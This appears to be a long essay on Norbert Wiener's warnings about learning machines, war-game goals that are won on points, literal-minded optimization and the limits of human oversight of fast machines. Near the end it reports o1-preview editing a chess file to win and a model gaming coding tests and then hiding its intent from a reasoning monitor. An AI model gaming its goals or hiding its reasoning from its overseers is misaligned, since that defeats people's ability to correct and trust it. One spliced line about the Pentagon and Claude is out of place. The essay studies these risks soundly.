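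But Wiener gave no example of Soviet strategists doing this, and mentioned only evidence "rather in deed than in words". Official Soviet publications of the early 1950s denounced cybernetics as a reactionary pseudoscience, which doesn't rule out secret work on game theory but hardly supports his suspicion. He had better evidence about his own country. The RAND Corporation, an Air Force-funded research institute, had employed game theorists since the late 1940s and had von Neumann as a consultant. Even there, the theory worked best on small problems like the one above, and nobody had a table of payoffs for a whole war.

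I think Wiener was mainly criticizing the people who used the mathematics. He wrote of "a machine-like group of men devoted to the formation of policy". Whether this was fair to Washington is debatable, because at least one senior adviser was asking about ends as well as means. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the building of the atomic bomb, had urged the country to try again to negotiate with the Soviet Union before going ahead with hydrogen bombs. But in 1954 the government declared him a security risk after humiliating hearings, and Heims thinks this disagreement led to the hearings.

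### Know-how and "know-what"

In the bomber example, somebody has to decide that one target is worth 3 and the other 1, and that the raid should happen at all. Skill with the calculation does not help with these decisions. Wiener called the ability to make them "know-what", in contrast to the American "know-how" that newspapers had been praising since the atomic bomb. With know-what, people determine "not only how to accomplish our purposes, but what our purposes are to be". He thought the United States had little of it.

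Wiener gave the example of a prominent engineer who bought an expensive player piano. After a week or two it became clear that the man was fascinated by the mechanism and had no particular interest in the music. Wiener thought this attitude was admirable in a schoolboy, but was less sure about it in someone on whom the future of a country depended.

Wiener thought that before people hand a decision to a machine, they should examine the principles on which it works and make sure they can accept them. Afterwards, they should still take full responsibility for the choice. He feared that Americans would be so impressed by the machine's dexterity that they would skip the examination and then forget their responsibility.

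Dubarle had proposed adding some serious anthropologists and perhaps a philosopher to the teams developing cybernetics. Wiener agreed because he wanted somebody to ask why people wished to control others. This remedy is rather weak, because a philosopher on the staff makes little difference unless the people in charge are willing to change their aims. RAND had a social science division by the end of the 1940s and employed philosophers too, and it went on studying how to fight a nuclear war.

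Wiener ended the chapter by extending the word "machine" to organizations. He argued that if an organization uses people as "cogs and levers and rods", it matters little that they are flesh and blood. Bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations can be machines in this sense, and people who ask them the wrong questions will get the wrong answers.

Louis Couffignal, the pioneer of French calculating machines, modelled his design on an office full of human calculators and described the design task as mainly a problem in the scientific organization of work. Triclot sees Dubarle's governing machine as the same idea on a much larger scale. Couffignal's machine had no stored program or large memory, and the project failed in 1952.

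The comparison can go too far. If drill or rules were enough to make an organization a machine, every army and office would be one, and the word would mean very little. Wiener set a narrower condition, that people become parts of a machine when an organization uses them "not in their full right as responsible human beings". On this view, a clerk who can question an order and expect an answer is not part of a machine, even if he spends most of his day following procedures.

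### The gadget worshiper

By 1961, Wiener believed that the social dangers he had described in both books had "risen well above the horizon". He returned to them in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a book on cybernetics and religion. In it he compared the misuse of automation to sorcery, which he saw as the use of a sacred power for selfish ends. The modern sorcerer used automation for personal profit or to start a nuclear war.

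Wiener called this type of man a "gadget worshiper". He may be an engineer or an organizer of engineers, under capitalism or communism. He is impatient with human beings because they are unreliable and unpredictable, and he chooses meek subordinates with little initiative. He is delighted to find that a machine can do some of their work, because it is fast and obedient and won't question him, even when he is doing something morally doubtful.

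Wiener suspected another motive, though he admitted that it was harder to prove in any particular case. People want to avoid responsibility for a dangerous decision, so they place it on chance, on superiors whose policies they cannot question, or on a device that they don't fully understand but presume to be objective. His examples included shipwrecked sailors who draw lots to decide which of them to eat first, officers who give a firing squad some blank cartridges, and Adolf Eichmann, who organized the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps and argued at his trial in 1961 that he had only obeyed orders. Wiener expected the next atomic war to be the last, and he thought the official who pushed the button would soothe his conscience in the same way, whichever side he was on.

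A firing squad shows how little doubt it takes to ease a person's sense of responsibility for a killing. If one rifle in five holds a blank, each soldier has an 80 per cent chance of having fired a live round. The prisoner still dies, but each soldier can hope that he fired the blank.

The sailors are a less convincing example. If one of them must die, drawing lots may be the fairest way to choose, and much better than letting the strongest decide. They can all accept responsibility for holding the draw. Wiener treated chance as a way of hiding from a decision, but people sometimes use it because they have thought hard about the decision and want to be fair. Similarly, a commander who relies on an instrument because he has checked that it is more accurate than his own eyes isn't evading responsibility.

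Eichmann's defence failed, and Israel executed him in 1962. It is less clear how a court would deal with Wiener's official. He could say his superiors had ordered him to push the button, and they could say they had relied on a computer's warning. A court can also try whoever gave an order, but nobody may seem responsible for a computer's calculation. This problem now recurs in arguments about accountability for autonomous weapons.

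### Is this a warning about technology or about bureaucracy?

Much of what Wiener feared does not require a computer. Eichmann worked with railway timetables and typed orders. A well-drilled staff could do most of what Dubarle imagined, though more slowly, and Wiener himself said that leaders might govern mechanically without any machines.

But human subordinates sometimes refuse, as Wiener did when the missile researcher wrote to him, and the gadget worshiper has noticed this important difference between people and machines. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment at Yale, published in 1963, an experimenter told 40 volunteers to give another person increasingly severe electric shocks, which were fake. Twenty-six went to the highest level and 14 stopped. Such refusals offer a little protection against cruel orders. Forty machines in the volunteers' place would all have continued unless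 somebody had designed them to stop, and the Pentagon worried that Claude might have been designed that way.

A ruler who needs thousands of people to carry out a policy has to worry that some will refuse, leak or do the job badly. He has less to worry about if he needs only a few people and some machines. Technology and Society's *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* quotes Wiener's remark that people with "a power complex" find the mechanization of man a simple way to realize their ambitions. Wiener made a similar point about industry in a 1949 essay, which was unpublished at the time and is excerpted by BeyondTHC. He warned that if factory owners combined the new machines with the low value they already placed on human beings, the result would be "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty".

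So this was mainly a warning about power, with technology making an old problem worse. If that is right, banning a particular machine would have only a limited effect, because the same leaders could pursue the same policy with clerks. It would be more useful to make officials personally liable for what they order, protect subordinates who refuse, and make sure bad news reaches the top.

Wiener's proposals in 1948 were more modest. In a passage of *Cybernetics* reprinted in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he wrote that he and his colleagues could only hand their science over to "the world of Belsen and Hiroshima". The best they could do was help a large public understand it and keep their own work as far as possible from war and exploitation. He also tried to warn trade unions, and in 1949 he wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers,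 about automatic factories. Some people hoped that a better understanding of society would outweigh cybernetics' contribution to the concentration of power, but Wiener called this "a very slight hope".

All these remedies work best when events are slow and people understand their tools. An officer can refuse an order only if he has time to think and the order still has to pass through him. Personal liability will make a commander more careful only if he can roughly predict what his machine will do. By 1960, when Wiener published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, he no longer thought even the programmers could count on predicting this, because a machine that learned might develop strategies they had not foreseen.

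## How could a machine win a war game and lose the country?

In the early 1950s, Wiener still thought that the main dangers of machines came from their owners. He wrote in "The Future of Automatic Machinery" that the dangers of machines were "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", and did not come from machines having a will of their own. Samuel (1981), a former IBM engineer and a critic of Wiener's later work, quoted the line and thought it was still true.

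By the end of the decade Wiener was much more worried about the machines, and his main evidence was a checkers (draughts) program that Arthur Samuel had written. The 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings* already included a brief warning about machines that learn, but Wiener did not yet have a working example of a machine that could beat the person who programmed it.

### Samuel's checkers program

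Samuel (1901–1990) worked on machine learning from 1949 until the late 1960s. His obituary in *AI Magazine*, *Arthur Samuel*, compares games in artificial intelligence to fruit flies in genetics, because it is easy to measure a computer's play against a person's. His first checkers program ran in 1952. In 1955 he finished a version that learned, and he demonstrated it on television in February 1956.

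In his 1959 paper on the program, Samuel explained that checkers has simple rules and a definite goal, but is far too big to work out completely. He estimated that this would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of moves. A computer that examined three billion a second would need 10²¹ centuries.

Samuel's program looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions, as Shannon had proposed for chess. Each score was a weighted sum of features such as how freely the pieces could move. The program then worked backwards from the scores, assuming its opponent would always choose the reply worst for the program, and picked the move with the best outcome. Choosing a move usually took about 30 seconds.

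Samuel tried two ways of making his checkers program learn. In the first, the program stored the positions it had met and their scores, so that it could look them up and use the time saved to search further ahead. After saving about 53,000 positions, it played good openings and recognized most winning and losing endings, but its middle game had hardly improved.

The second way, which interested Wiener, was to let the program change the weights. It compared its score for a position with the score it calculated a move later, after looking ahead again. Suppose it had scored a position at +6 (+8 for mobility and −2 for control of the centre) and the later score was +10. The position was better than it had looked, so mobility probably deserved more weight and the centre less. The program kept a running record of how well each feature's sign agreed with the sign of these errors, and set the weights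 from that record.

The program had 38 features to choose from and used 16 at a time. Whenever a feature had been the least useful eight times, the program moved it to the back of the queue and tried another.

For practice, the program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over its weights. If Alpha failed three times, the program set Alpha's most important weight to zero to force it to play differently. In Samuel's first test of 28 games, Alpha began with 16 arbitrarily chosen features, all weighted equally.

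| Games | Alpha won | Alpha lost | Quality of play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 3 | 4 | Extremely poor |
| 8–14 | 6 | 1 | Improving, but still bad |
| 15–21 | 5 | 2 | "Tricky but beatable" |
| 22–28 | 2 | 5 | "A better-than-average player" |

Beta had been copying Alpha's weights and was a stronger opponent by the end, so Alpha's losses then don't mean that it was getting worse.

The learning was erratic, though, and at least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point. In early versions, comparing new scores with out-of-date ones caused oscillations, which Samuel likened to those in an electrical circuit with a long delay in its feedback loop. Wiener and Bigelow had met the same hunting in their predictor. Samuel made the program change its weights more cautiously, and in the next 28 games Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6.

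Samuel concluded that a computer could learn to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program after only 8 or 10 hours of play. Wiener put the figure at 10 to 20 hours in both 1960 and 1961, so he did not exaggerate the speed. But he acknowledged in *God and Golem, Inc.* that Samuel was no expert and had been able to beat the program again after some instruction and practice. Wiener still thought it mattered that the machine had won rather consistently for a considerable period.

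Other people rated Samuel's checkers program more highly than Wiener did. In 1962 it won a game against a strong player, Robert Nealey, and according to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, Samuel's work left the false impression that checkers was solved. Samuel's 1967 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, reported that his much improved program still could not outplay the masters.

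Wiener also simplified Samuel's method in the preface to the second edition of *Cybernetics*, where he described a machine that periodically stops and works out which weights best separate its wins from its losses. Samuel's program instead learned from each move, by adjusting its scores to agree with its own later scores. Wins and losses mattered mostly for deciding whether Beta should copy Alpha. Wiener's argument holds for both methods because it depends only on experience changing how the machine evaluates a position.

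### From checkers to nuclear war

Wiener first applied this argument to nuclear war in a lecture in Chicago on 27 December 1959, which *Science* published the following May. He repeated it in a new chapter of *Cybernetics* in 1961. He thought it quite possible that learning machines would one day decide when to push the button, and suspected that simpler automatic devices were already in use for push-button war.

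Samuel's program could learn by losing as many games as it needed to. A machine for fighting nuclear wars could not learn that way, because enough real wars to teach it would probably wipe out humanity first. Even if people survived, the weapons would have changed so much that lessons from earlier wars would no longer apply. So the machine would have to learn from war games, as officers do.

A war game needs a rule for deciding who has won. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener argued that a machine can learn any task with a clear, objective test of success, but no others. His example of a task it could not learn was the croquet match in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the balls are hedgehogs that keep unrolling and the Queen keeps changing the rules. Real wars are often more like this than checkers. Historians still argue about who won the War of 1812. The designers of a war game remove the uncertainty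 by awarding points, which makes learning possible, but the machine then learns to maximize its score.

Wiener wrote that if the war game's scoring does not match what the country really wants, the machine may find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifices everything else, including national survival.

A machine trained on war games would be more dangerous than an officer trained on the same games. An officer who loses 40 cities in an exercise and wins on points knows that it was an exercise. He would probably balk at the same plan in a real crisis, even if he could not say exactly what was wrong with the scoring. The machine's only information about cities is their value in the game. Wiener added that people use prejudice and "emotional compromises" to call destruction a victory, and that nobody should expect a machine to do the same.

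Wiener also doubted that the games would be realistic. He wrote in 1964 that war games had always lagged behind the facts, but that in the past an army had at least some veterans of recent fighting to correct them. No one had fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so estimates of the hunger, disease and demoralization that would follow were guesswork. He expected the guesses to be too low, because people who predicted little damage could present themselves as patriots, while generals and missile companies would lose much of their purpose if nuclear war made no sense.

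Wiener had some reason to worry, because Herman Kahn of RAND had argued in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) that a well-prepared United States could survive a nuclear war and rebuild its economy. But Wiener named nobody, and people can arrive at a low estimate honestly.

### The Monkey's Paw

Wiener called this kind of failure literal-mindedness, meaning that a machine pursues the goal as stated rather than as meant. He took the idea from stories about magic, some of which he had already discussed in *The Human Use of Human Beings*.

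His favourite was "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by the English writer W. W. Jacobs. A soldier back from India shows a couple a dried paw that grants three wishes. The husband wishes for £200. Soon a man from the factory where their son works comes to say that the machinery has killed him. The company accepts no responsibility, but it is giving the family £200. The parents wish for their son to come back, and then they hear a knock at the door. They realize what must be standing there, and they use the third wish to send it away.

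The father in "The Monkey's Paw" got exactly the money he wished for, but as compensation for his son's death. He hadn't thought to say that he wanted his son to live, because a person would have known that without being told. Wiener thought that "we shall find the ghost knocking at our door" if we make the same mistake when we ask a machine for victory.

Wiener's other tales are weaker examples of the danger of a badly worded request. In Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy enchants a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns. The broom follows his order literally, but the immediate problem is that he has forgotten the spell that stops it, and Wiener treated being unable to stop a machine as a separate danger. In the *Arabian Nights* story, a fisherman frees a genie who has sworn to kill whoever rescues him, and the fisherman hasn't requested anything.

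The comparison with the Monkey's Paw is a little unfair to machines. A family could receive £200 in many harmless ways, but the paw picks a horrible one because its maker wanted to show that people should not defy fate. A machine has no such motive, so if it could get the money just as easily from a forgotten savings account, there would be no reason to expect it to kill anyone. It becomes dangerous when the harmful route scores better than the harmless ones, which is likely in a game that awards points for destruction.

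Wiener also gave an example without magic. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity. The factory runs as programmed, and he goes bankrupt because he did not stop production six months earlier and now has a huge stock of bottles he cannot sell.

### A strike that wins on points

The following illustration uses made-up numbers. Suppose that a war game awards 3 points for every enemy missile site destroyed and deducts 1 point for every city lost at home. A surprise attack would destroy 90 sites, and the enemy would retaliate against 40 cities. The attack therefore scores

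(90 × 3) − (40 × 1) = 230

while holding fire scores 0. A machine trained to win this game will attack. If the designers make each city worth *c* points, the score becomes 270 − 40*c*, which is below zero only when *c* is more than 6.75.

| Points per city | Score for attacking | Score for holding fire |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 230 | 0 |
| 5 | 70 | 0 |
| 6.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −130 | 0 |

More practice would not help. The machine would get better at finding missile sites, but learning would not change the value of a city, because that value is part of the game. Similarly, Samuel's program could change the weights of its 16 features but not the extra term that counted pieces, because Samuel had used that term to define the task.

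Raising the penalty for each lost city helps only up to a point. At 7 points per city, the attack scores −10, so the machine holds fire. Then it finds a plan that destroys 95 sites while losing the same number of cities. That plan scores 285 − 280 = 5, so the machine attacks.

The designers also have to get the facts right. Suppose they value a city at 10 points but, like the optimists Wiener complained about, expect to lose only 20 cities. The machine will calculate 270 − 200 = 70 and attack, although the true score is −130.

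A military planner might fairly object that holding fire is also risky, because the enemy might attack first. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a surprise attack that would destroy 100 cities, then holding fire loses 10 cities on average. Attacking now scores higher whenever 270 − 40*c* is greater than −10*c*, which is true for any *c* below 9. So a more realistic game can make the machine more aggressive, and the result depends on a probability that no one can measure.

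Wiener proposed making the country's survival a condition of victory. A plan that failed this condition would lose, however many missile sites it destroyed. This is much better than giving cities a point value, because points gained elsewhere can't offset the loss of the country. But someone still has to define survival. If it meant only that the government could still issue orders, a plan could meet the condition even if the only survivors were a few hundred officials in a bunker.

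### The perfect opponent

Wiener had another objection to basing military decisions on game theory. In von Neumann's theory, a player works backwards from the end of the game and assumes that his opponent will always make the best possible reply. This method is ideal for ticktacktoe, which people understand completely. Nobody can apply it properly to a more complicated game, and Wiener thought that trying to was often a mistake, because the opponent has limitations too.

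Wiener gave the example of Admiral Nelson, who knew that the British fleet had spent years at sea and that his continental enemies had much less experience. If Nelson had assumed that they were as good as he was, he would have fought cautiously. He might still have won, but not quickly enough to set up the blockade that Wiener thought brought Napoleon down. Napoleon had similarly counted on the rigid thinking of the Austrian general Wurmser in Italy.

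Both commanders relied on their opponents' records. Wiener saw the same pattern in a fight between a mongoose and a cobra. The mongoose makes a series of feints, each a little earlier relative to the snake's strike, until it can bite while the cobra is fully extended. The cobra treats each strike as a separate event, while the mongoose uses what has happened in the fight so far.

Wiener believed a good player has to think on several levels. The player chooses a move, compares the policies that worked in past games, and judges how much of the past is still relevant. There is always another level above, so Wiener thought looking for the best policy on every level at once would lead only to confusion.

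This is a good account of how people play chess and of how Samuel's program improved, but it is little help with nuclear war, since neither side has a record of fighting one. A machine trained on war games would have to learn from whoever played the enemy. In an American exercise, an American officer would usually play the Russian side, so the machine might become very good at beating American officers rather than Russian ones.

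The examples are also rather selective, since Napoleon's confidence served him badly when he invaded Russia in 1812. Wiener complained that assuming a perfect opponent leads to indecisive action, "often not much better than a defeat", but in a nuclear crisis an indecisive result means nobody has fired, which is far better than most alternatives.

A more serious problem with applying the theory to nuclear war is that it assumes a perfect opponent who gains whatever the player loses, whereas two countries with nuclear weapons both lose if they use them. The economist Thomas Schelling developed this point in *The Strategy of Conflict*, published in the same year as Wiener's article. The war game in the illustration has a related flaw, because it rewards damage to the other side as if that were valuable in itself.

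Wiener's friends expected computers to play chess at master level within 10 to 25 years. Belle, a Bell Laboratories machine, earned a master's rating in 1983, 23 years after the article. In 2007 a team at the University of Alberta proved that checkers, like ticktacktoe, is a draw if neither side makes a mistake.

### Samuel's refutation

Samuel replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960, in an article he called a refutation. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote, in a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine does not work by magic, has no will and, apart from the occasional malfunction, produces only what someone has put into it.

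Samuel accepted that a machine might seem to have intentions, but he argued that these were always the programmer's, either specified in advance or derived from those by rules the programmer had also specified. The machine could do nothing until somebody told it how to proceed. He thought there would always be a gap between carrying out human wishes, however elaborately, and having a will of one's own. In his view, anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

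Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the new field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In March 1981, he sent the mathematician P. R. Masani comments on Wiener's essay about automatic machinery, and admitted in a covering letter that he disagreed with Wiener so much that he had found it hard to write a satisfactory review. In his drafts, he praised the essay as level-headed but saw "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" in the *Science* article. He thought Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified, and in one draft he added that people who took Wiener's side were "flaying the computer for man's failings".

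### Who was right?

Samuel and Wiener were arguing about whether a machine has a will, whether it can surprise its programmer, and what happens if somebody gives it the wrong goal.

Samuel's first objection was right about the machines of 1960. His program did not want to win in any ordinary sense, and would have played to lose just as well if given that goal. Wiener had invited the objection by comparing machines to slaves. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, he wrote, but complete intelligence and complete obedience are incompatible, and many clever Greek slaves must have ended up controlling their Roman masters. He thought that better machines would bring a similar reversal closer. Although this comparison suggests a machine with a will, the war-game argument doesn't depend on one, because its machine does exactly what its goal requires.

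Wiener had the better case on surprise, and some of the best evidence for it is in Samuel's own paper. After 13 or 14 games in the second series of tests, the program found and corrected wrong starting signs on many of its features, which had made it count advantages as disadvantages or the other way round. Samuel had put in the rule for making corrections but not the right signs. "Nothing comes out which has not been put in" is true of this case only in the sense that the axioms already contain every theorem, and mathematicians still find theorems surprising. Wiener made a similar reply in *God and Golem, Inc.* If Samuel had foreseen all the program's new habits, he would have had no trouble beating it.

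Wiener and Samuel were closer to agreeing about the danger of a wrong goal than either seemed to think. If a machine returns only what people put in, it will also carry out their mistakes. Samuel knew this from experience with his checkers program. He noted that if he reversed the sign of the term that counted pieces, the program would play "give-away" checkers, where the aim is to lose pieces, and practice would only make it better at losing them.

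A footnote in his paper describes a subtler version. The program learned by making each score agree with a later one, so it could have met its learning target perfectly by counting the squares on the board, a number that never changes and has no bearing on who is winning. Samuel prevented this by forcing it to keep counting pieces. A year before he told Wiener that there was nothing to fear, he had found and fixed a way for a program to meet its target without doing its job.

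Samuel could fix such problems because everyone agrees on what it means to win at checkers. People don't agree on what it means to win a war, and he does not seem to have answered that part of the argument. His complaint about blaming computers for human failings also misses Wiener's point, since choosing a bad definition of victory is a human failing. Wiener said much the same when he called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness" in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a U.S. News & World Report interview from shortly before his death in 1964.

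Recent AI systems have made the problem easier to see. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) told language models to win against a powerful chess program. OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes edited the file that stored the position so that it was winning, and the chess program resigned. No one had taught it to do this for the experiment. In one run, it reasoned that the task was to win, not necessarily to win fairly.

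*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025) describes a case from training at OpenAI. A model was rewarded when the code it wrote passed a set of tests, and it found ways to pass without solving the problem, such as making the program exit before all the tests had run. It often stated this plan openly in its written reasoning. When the researchers experimentally penalized reasoning that showed an intention to cheat, the model learned to hide the intention and went on cheating. As with the £200, the researchers got what they had literally specified, which was less talk of cheating.

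These cases support Wiener's warnings about surprise and misstated goals, and neither problem requires a machine with a will. They also show where his account is dated, because he imagined a machine with no information beyond the rules of its game. A modern language model has been trained on a great deal of writing about what people value, and if asked to plan a war, it may well mention civilian deaths without prompting. But o1-preview could distinguish winning from winning fairly, and it still cheated in some games. A machine may correctly interpret what people meant and still do something else, if its training rewarded that. Researchers have since tested how language models behave in war games.

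In most uses, such behaviour is tolerable if it is rare and somebody notices it. Samuel found most of his program's faults by watching it play badly, and he changed it before the next series of games. A single failure by a machine in charge of nuclear weapons could be catastrophic, so its designers would have to find the mistake in its scoring before it was used in earnest.

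## Why might people be unable to stop a fast machine in time?

In the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*, Wiener argued that people can turn off a machine in time only if they know that the danger point has come. He was responding to people who repeatedly told him that learning machines posed no new danger because their owners could turn them off whenever they liked. Having built the machine does not guarantee that its maker will know when to stop it, as Samuel had found when his own checkers program beat him.

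Wiener had conceded to his critics in *Science* the year before that perhaps people can in principle eventually understand the behaviour of any machine they build. But he wrote that understanding it might take them longer than the machine needs to finish its task, possibly by years or generations. Their criticism of the machine could then be "ineffective until long after it is relevant". He compared this to a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react. At 100 kilometres an hour, a driver who takes a second and a half to brake travels about 42 metres before the car begins to slow down.

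Learning makes the delay longer. Someone who programs a machine to improve its own policy no longer follows many of the steps by which it reaches a conclusion. Samuel could see every move his checkers program made and look up its weights, but he could not have quickly worked out from either what the program was leading up to.

### Working muscles, no sense of position

Wiener explained the missing information by comparing it to ataxia, or badly coordinated movement. One form occurs in tabes dorsalis, a late effect of syphilis that damages the part of the spinal cord carrying sensation from the legs. The patient isn't paralysed and can move his legs when asked. But he can't feel where they are, so he has to watch the ground as he walks, and he falls over if blindfolded. Wiener thought that ataxia could be as disabling as paralysis. A person with a working off switch is in much the same position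 if the machine takes in data and acts on it faster than he can follow.

Railways had dealt with a simple version of this problem. A signalman pulls levers to move distant signals and switches, but a switch may have frozen or snow may have bent a signal arm. So each signal and switch has a "telltale" in the signal tower that shows its actual position. The signalman acts on the telltales and doesn't assume that his orders have worked.

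A telltale is easy to design for a railway switch, which has only a few possible positions, but much harder to design for danger, because people may disagree about what danger looks like. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026) describes an attempt to build an automatic alarm for AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. To judge the alarm's timing, the researchers needed people to mark where an agent had gone far enough wrong to need interrupting. In a very small test, three people applied the same written criteria to the same record of an agent's work and barely agreed, even though the record was finished and they did not have to keep up with a running machine.

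### Three hundred actions too late

The gap between the speed at which a machine acts and the speed at which people can understand and correct it is a time-scale mismatch. Wiener gave no figures for it, so the ones here are made up. Suppose a machine acts every 0.1 seconds, and its operator needs 30 seconds to notice that something is wrong and decide to stop it. The machine will take

30 ÷ 0.1 = 300

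more actions before the operator presses the switch. An exceptional operator who needs only 15 seconds still allows 150. If the next model of the machine is ten times as fast, even he allows 1,500. People can't speed up at anything like the rate that computers do.

How much 300 actions matter depends on whether they can be undone. If a machine has adjusted the heating 300 times, someone can adjust it back. Wiener was worried about action that was both fast and "irrevocable", and a single missile launch would be enough to cause harm that no one could reverse.

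He also thought that two controllers on very different time scales would work badly together, whichever was faster. His example of a person as the faster partner was a scientist contributing to the development of science. Fifty years of that process are like a day in one person's life, so a scientist can see only a small part of what his work will lead to.

Today's AI agents can also act too slowly. In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026), an agent playing a colour-matching game looked at the screen and correctly chose the cyan square. It took 5.8 seconds to produce the click, and by then the squares had moved, so the click would have hit an orange one. A separate program watching the screen cancelled the click, and the agent chose again. A slow human supervisor makes the same kind of error, choosing correctly for a situation that has changed by the time they act.

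### A correction that arrives one step late

An operator may prefer to steer a machine back on course rather than stop it. This can also go wrong if he is working from old information, as another made-up example shows. A machine starts 10 units away from where the operator wants it, and at each step he applies a correction of 1.5 times the error he sees. If he sees the current error *e*, the next one is

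*e* − 1.5*e* = −0.5*e*

so the machine overshoots, but by half as much each time. If he sees the error from one step earlier, the rule becomes

next error = current error − 1.5 × previous error

At the first step he has no earlier reading, so he does nothing.

| Step | Error when he corrects the current error | Error when he corrects the error one step old |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −5 | 10 |
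| 2 | 2.5 | −5 |
| 3 | −1.25 | −20 |
| 4 | 0.63 | −12.5 |
| 5 | −0.31 | 17.5 |
| 6 | 0.16 | 36.25 |
| 7 | −0.08 | 10 |
| 8 | 0.04 | −44.4 |

The trouble starts at step 2, when the machine has already passed its target and is at −5 but the operator still sees the earlier 10. He subtracts another 15 and sends it to −20. At step 7 the machine passes through 10 on its way to −44, so the 10 is not a sign of recovery. The swings keep growing without limit, although the operator is following the same rule that worked when his information was current.

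The operator could fix this by making smaller corrections. If his information is current, the machine will eventually settle as long as each correction is less than twice the error. If it is one step old, each correction must be less than the error itself. Wiener found the same limit in *Cybernetics* for a simpler loop containing only a fixed delay, which is steady only if the signal comes back weaker than it went out. The limit shrinks as the delay grows. At 300 steps, the delay in the previous example, the operator can safely correct only about half of 1 per cent of the error at each step. Corrections that small would keep the machine steady but would be of little use in an emergency.

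Stopping the machine altogether avoids the swings, but it creates other dangers if the machine is driving a car in the fast lane of a motorway or defending a ship under attack.

### Handles, critics and fail-safe pumps

Wiener's main remedy was to keep people inside the feedback loop. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, he pointed out that people usually get what they want in stages. They compare each intermediate result with what they expected, and can turn back if they don't like it. If nobody can inspect a machine until it has reached its final goal, people lose the chance to turn back, so a badly stated goal becomes much more dangerous.

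Wiener thought that a translation computer should offer several versions of each sentence, and that an expert translator should choose among them and correct the machine until it improved. Similarly, a medical computer could pick out useful evidence and leave the doctor to complete the diagnosis. Both arrangements need a competent human critic with enough time to think. He admitted that no one could supply such a critic for nuclear war, in which "there are no experts".

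For faster machines, he wanted a way to take over. He said he would hate to ride in the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric sensors unless it had a handle he could use if it was about to hit a tree. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes a modern equivalent, in which a driver has got out and is watching her car park itself near a tree. She can stop the car, or stand between it and the tree so that its sensors detect an obstacle sooner. Such interventions work only within a certain period. A handle is little help to a passenger who sees the tree half a second before the crash, or who has fallen asleep because he has never had to intervene.

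Drivers on icy roads can learn early how slippery the road is by giving the steering wheel small, quick turns, too slight to cause a serious skid. Wiener called this "informative feedback" and thought engineers could build it into machines. Testing a military system in small exercises before relying on it is similar. But he warned that the method works only if the response to the small, quick test is a good guide to the response that matters. A machine might behave perfectly in every exercise and still fail in a situation that none of them resembled.

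Another approach, fail-safe design, makes sure that devices break down harmlessly. Wiener's example was a pump. If it is going to fail, it is often much better for it to empty itself of water than to explode under pressure. Fail-safe devices were then popular as a protection against accidental nuclear war, and he accepted that they were useful and perhaps necessary. But the pump's designer has to know that pressure is the danger. Fail-safe design is of very little value against a danger that nobody has recognized, and Wiener thought that the most serious dangers "do not bear a label on their face". Fail-safe design also deals only with breakdowns, and the war-game machine that sacrifices the country for points has not broken down.

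### Slow machines, preset limits and airbags

Many machines are slow enough for people to supervise. Wiener knew from physiology that slow control can be enough. The body controls its temperature and blood chemistry partly through slow nerves and hormones, which works because few changes in either do serious damage within a fraction of a second. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people supervising a robot as it explored had time to watch it reach a dead end and decide whether to help. Experienced operators tended to wait longer than novices, and one thought afterwards that the robot would have found a better route if he had been more patient.

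Even with slow machines, people don't always know what to do. *Q-OIL* (2026) reports on eight people who supervised a simulated robot over about 2,000 runs. They usually stepped in when it stopped making progress. Their action was better than the robot's in 52 to 70 per cent of corrections, so at the lower end nearly half of their corrections were no improvement. Wiener's bottle factory was slow too, and its owner still didn't learn in time that the bottles weren't selling.

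A more promising answer is to set limits beforehand. The signalman's levers interlock so that he can't choose some of the most disastrous combinations, however confused or hurried he is, and designers can restrict a machine in the same way. Like fail-safe design, interlocks protect only against problems that somebody has thought of. But a cap on the total number of actions also limits the harm from dangers that nobody foresaw.

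Suppose the machine in the earlier example has to pause after every 20 actions until its operator approves the next batch. It can then take at most 20 actions before somebody looks, instead of 300. But if each review takes 30 seconds, the machine works for only 2 seconds in every 32, a sixteenth of its full speed. Its owners will be tempted to raise the cap, especially if a competitor has none.

Some protective devices are useful only because they act without human input. An airbag has to inflate within a few hundredths of a second of a crash, and many cars can now brake automatically before a collision, which is a good solution to Wiener's problem of the driver and the wall. Ships need similarly fast defences against missiles. A missile detected 15 kilometres away arrives in 50 seconds at 300 metres a second. At 900 metres a second it arrives in about 17, too soon for an operator who needs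 30 seconds to decide. Gunners had needed Wiener's wartime predictor for the same reason.

The strongest objection to requiring a person's approval for every action is that the person may not be able to respond in time. Someone still decides when to switch on a ship's automatic defence and what it may shoot at, but must do so before knowing exactly what will fly into range. Switching it on is much easier to justify when the only fast objects nearby are likely to be missiles than when the ship is under a busy airline route.

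### Do people catch the errors?

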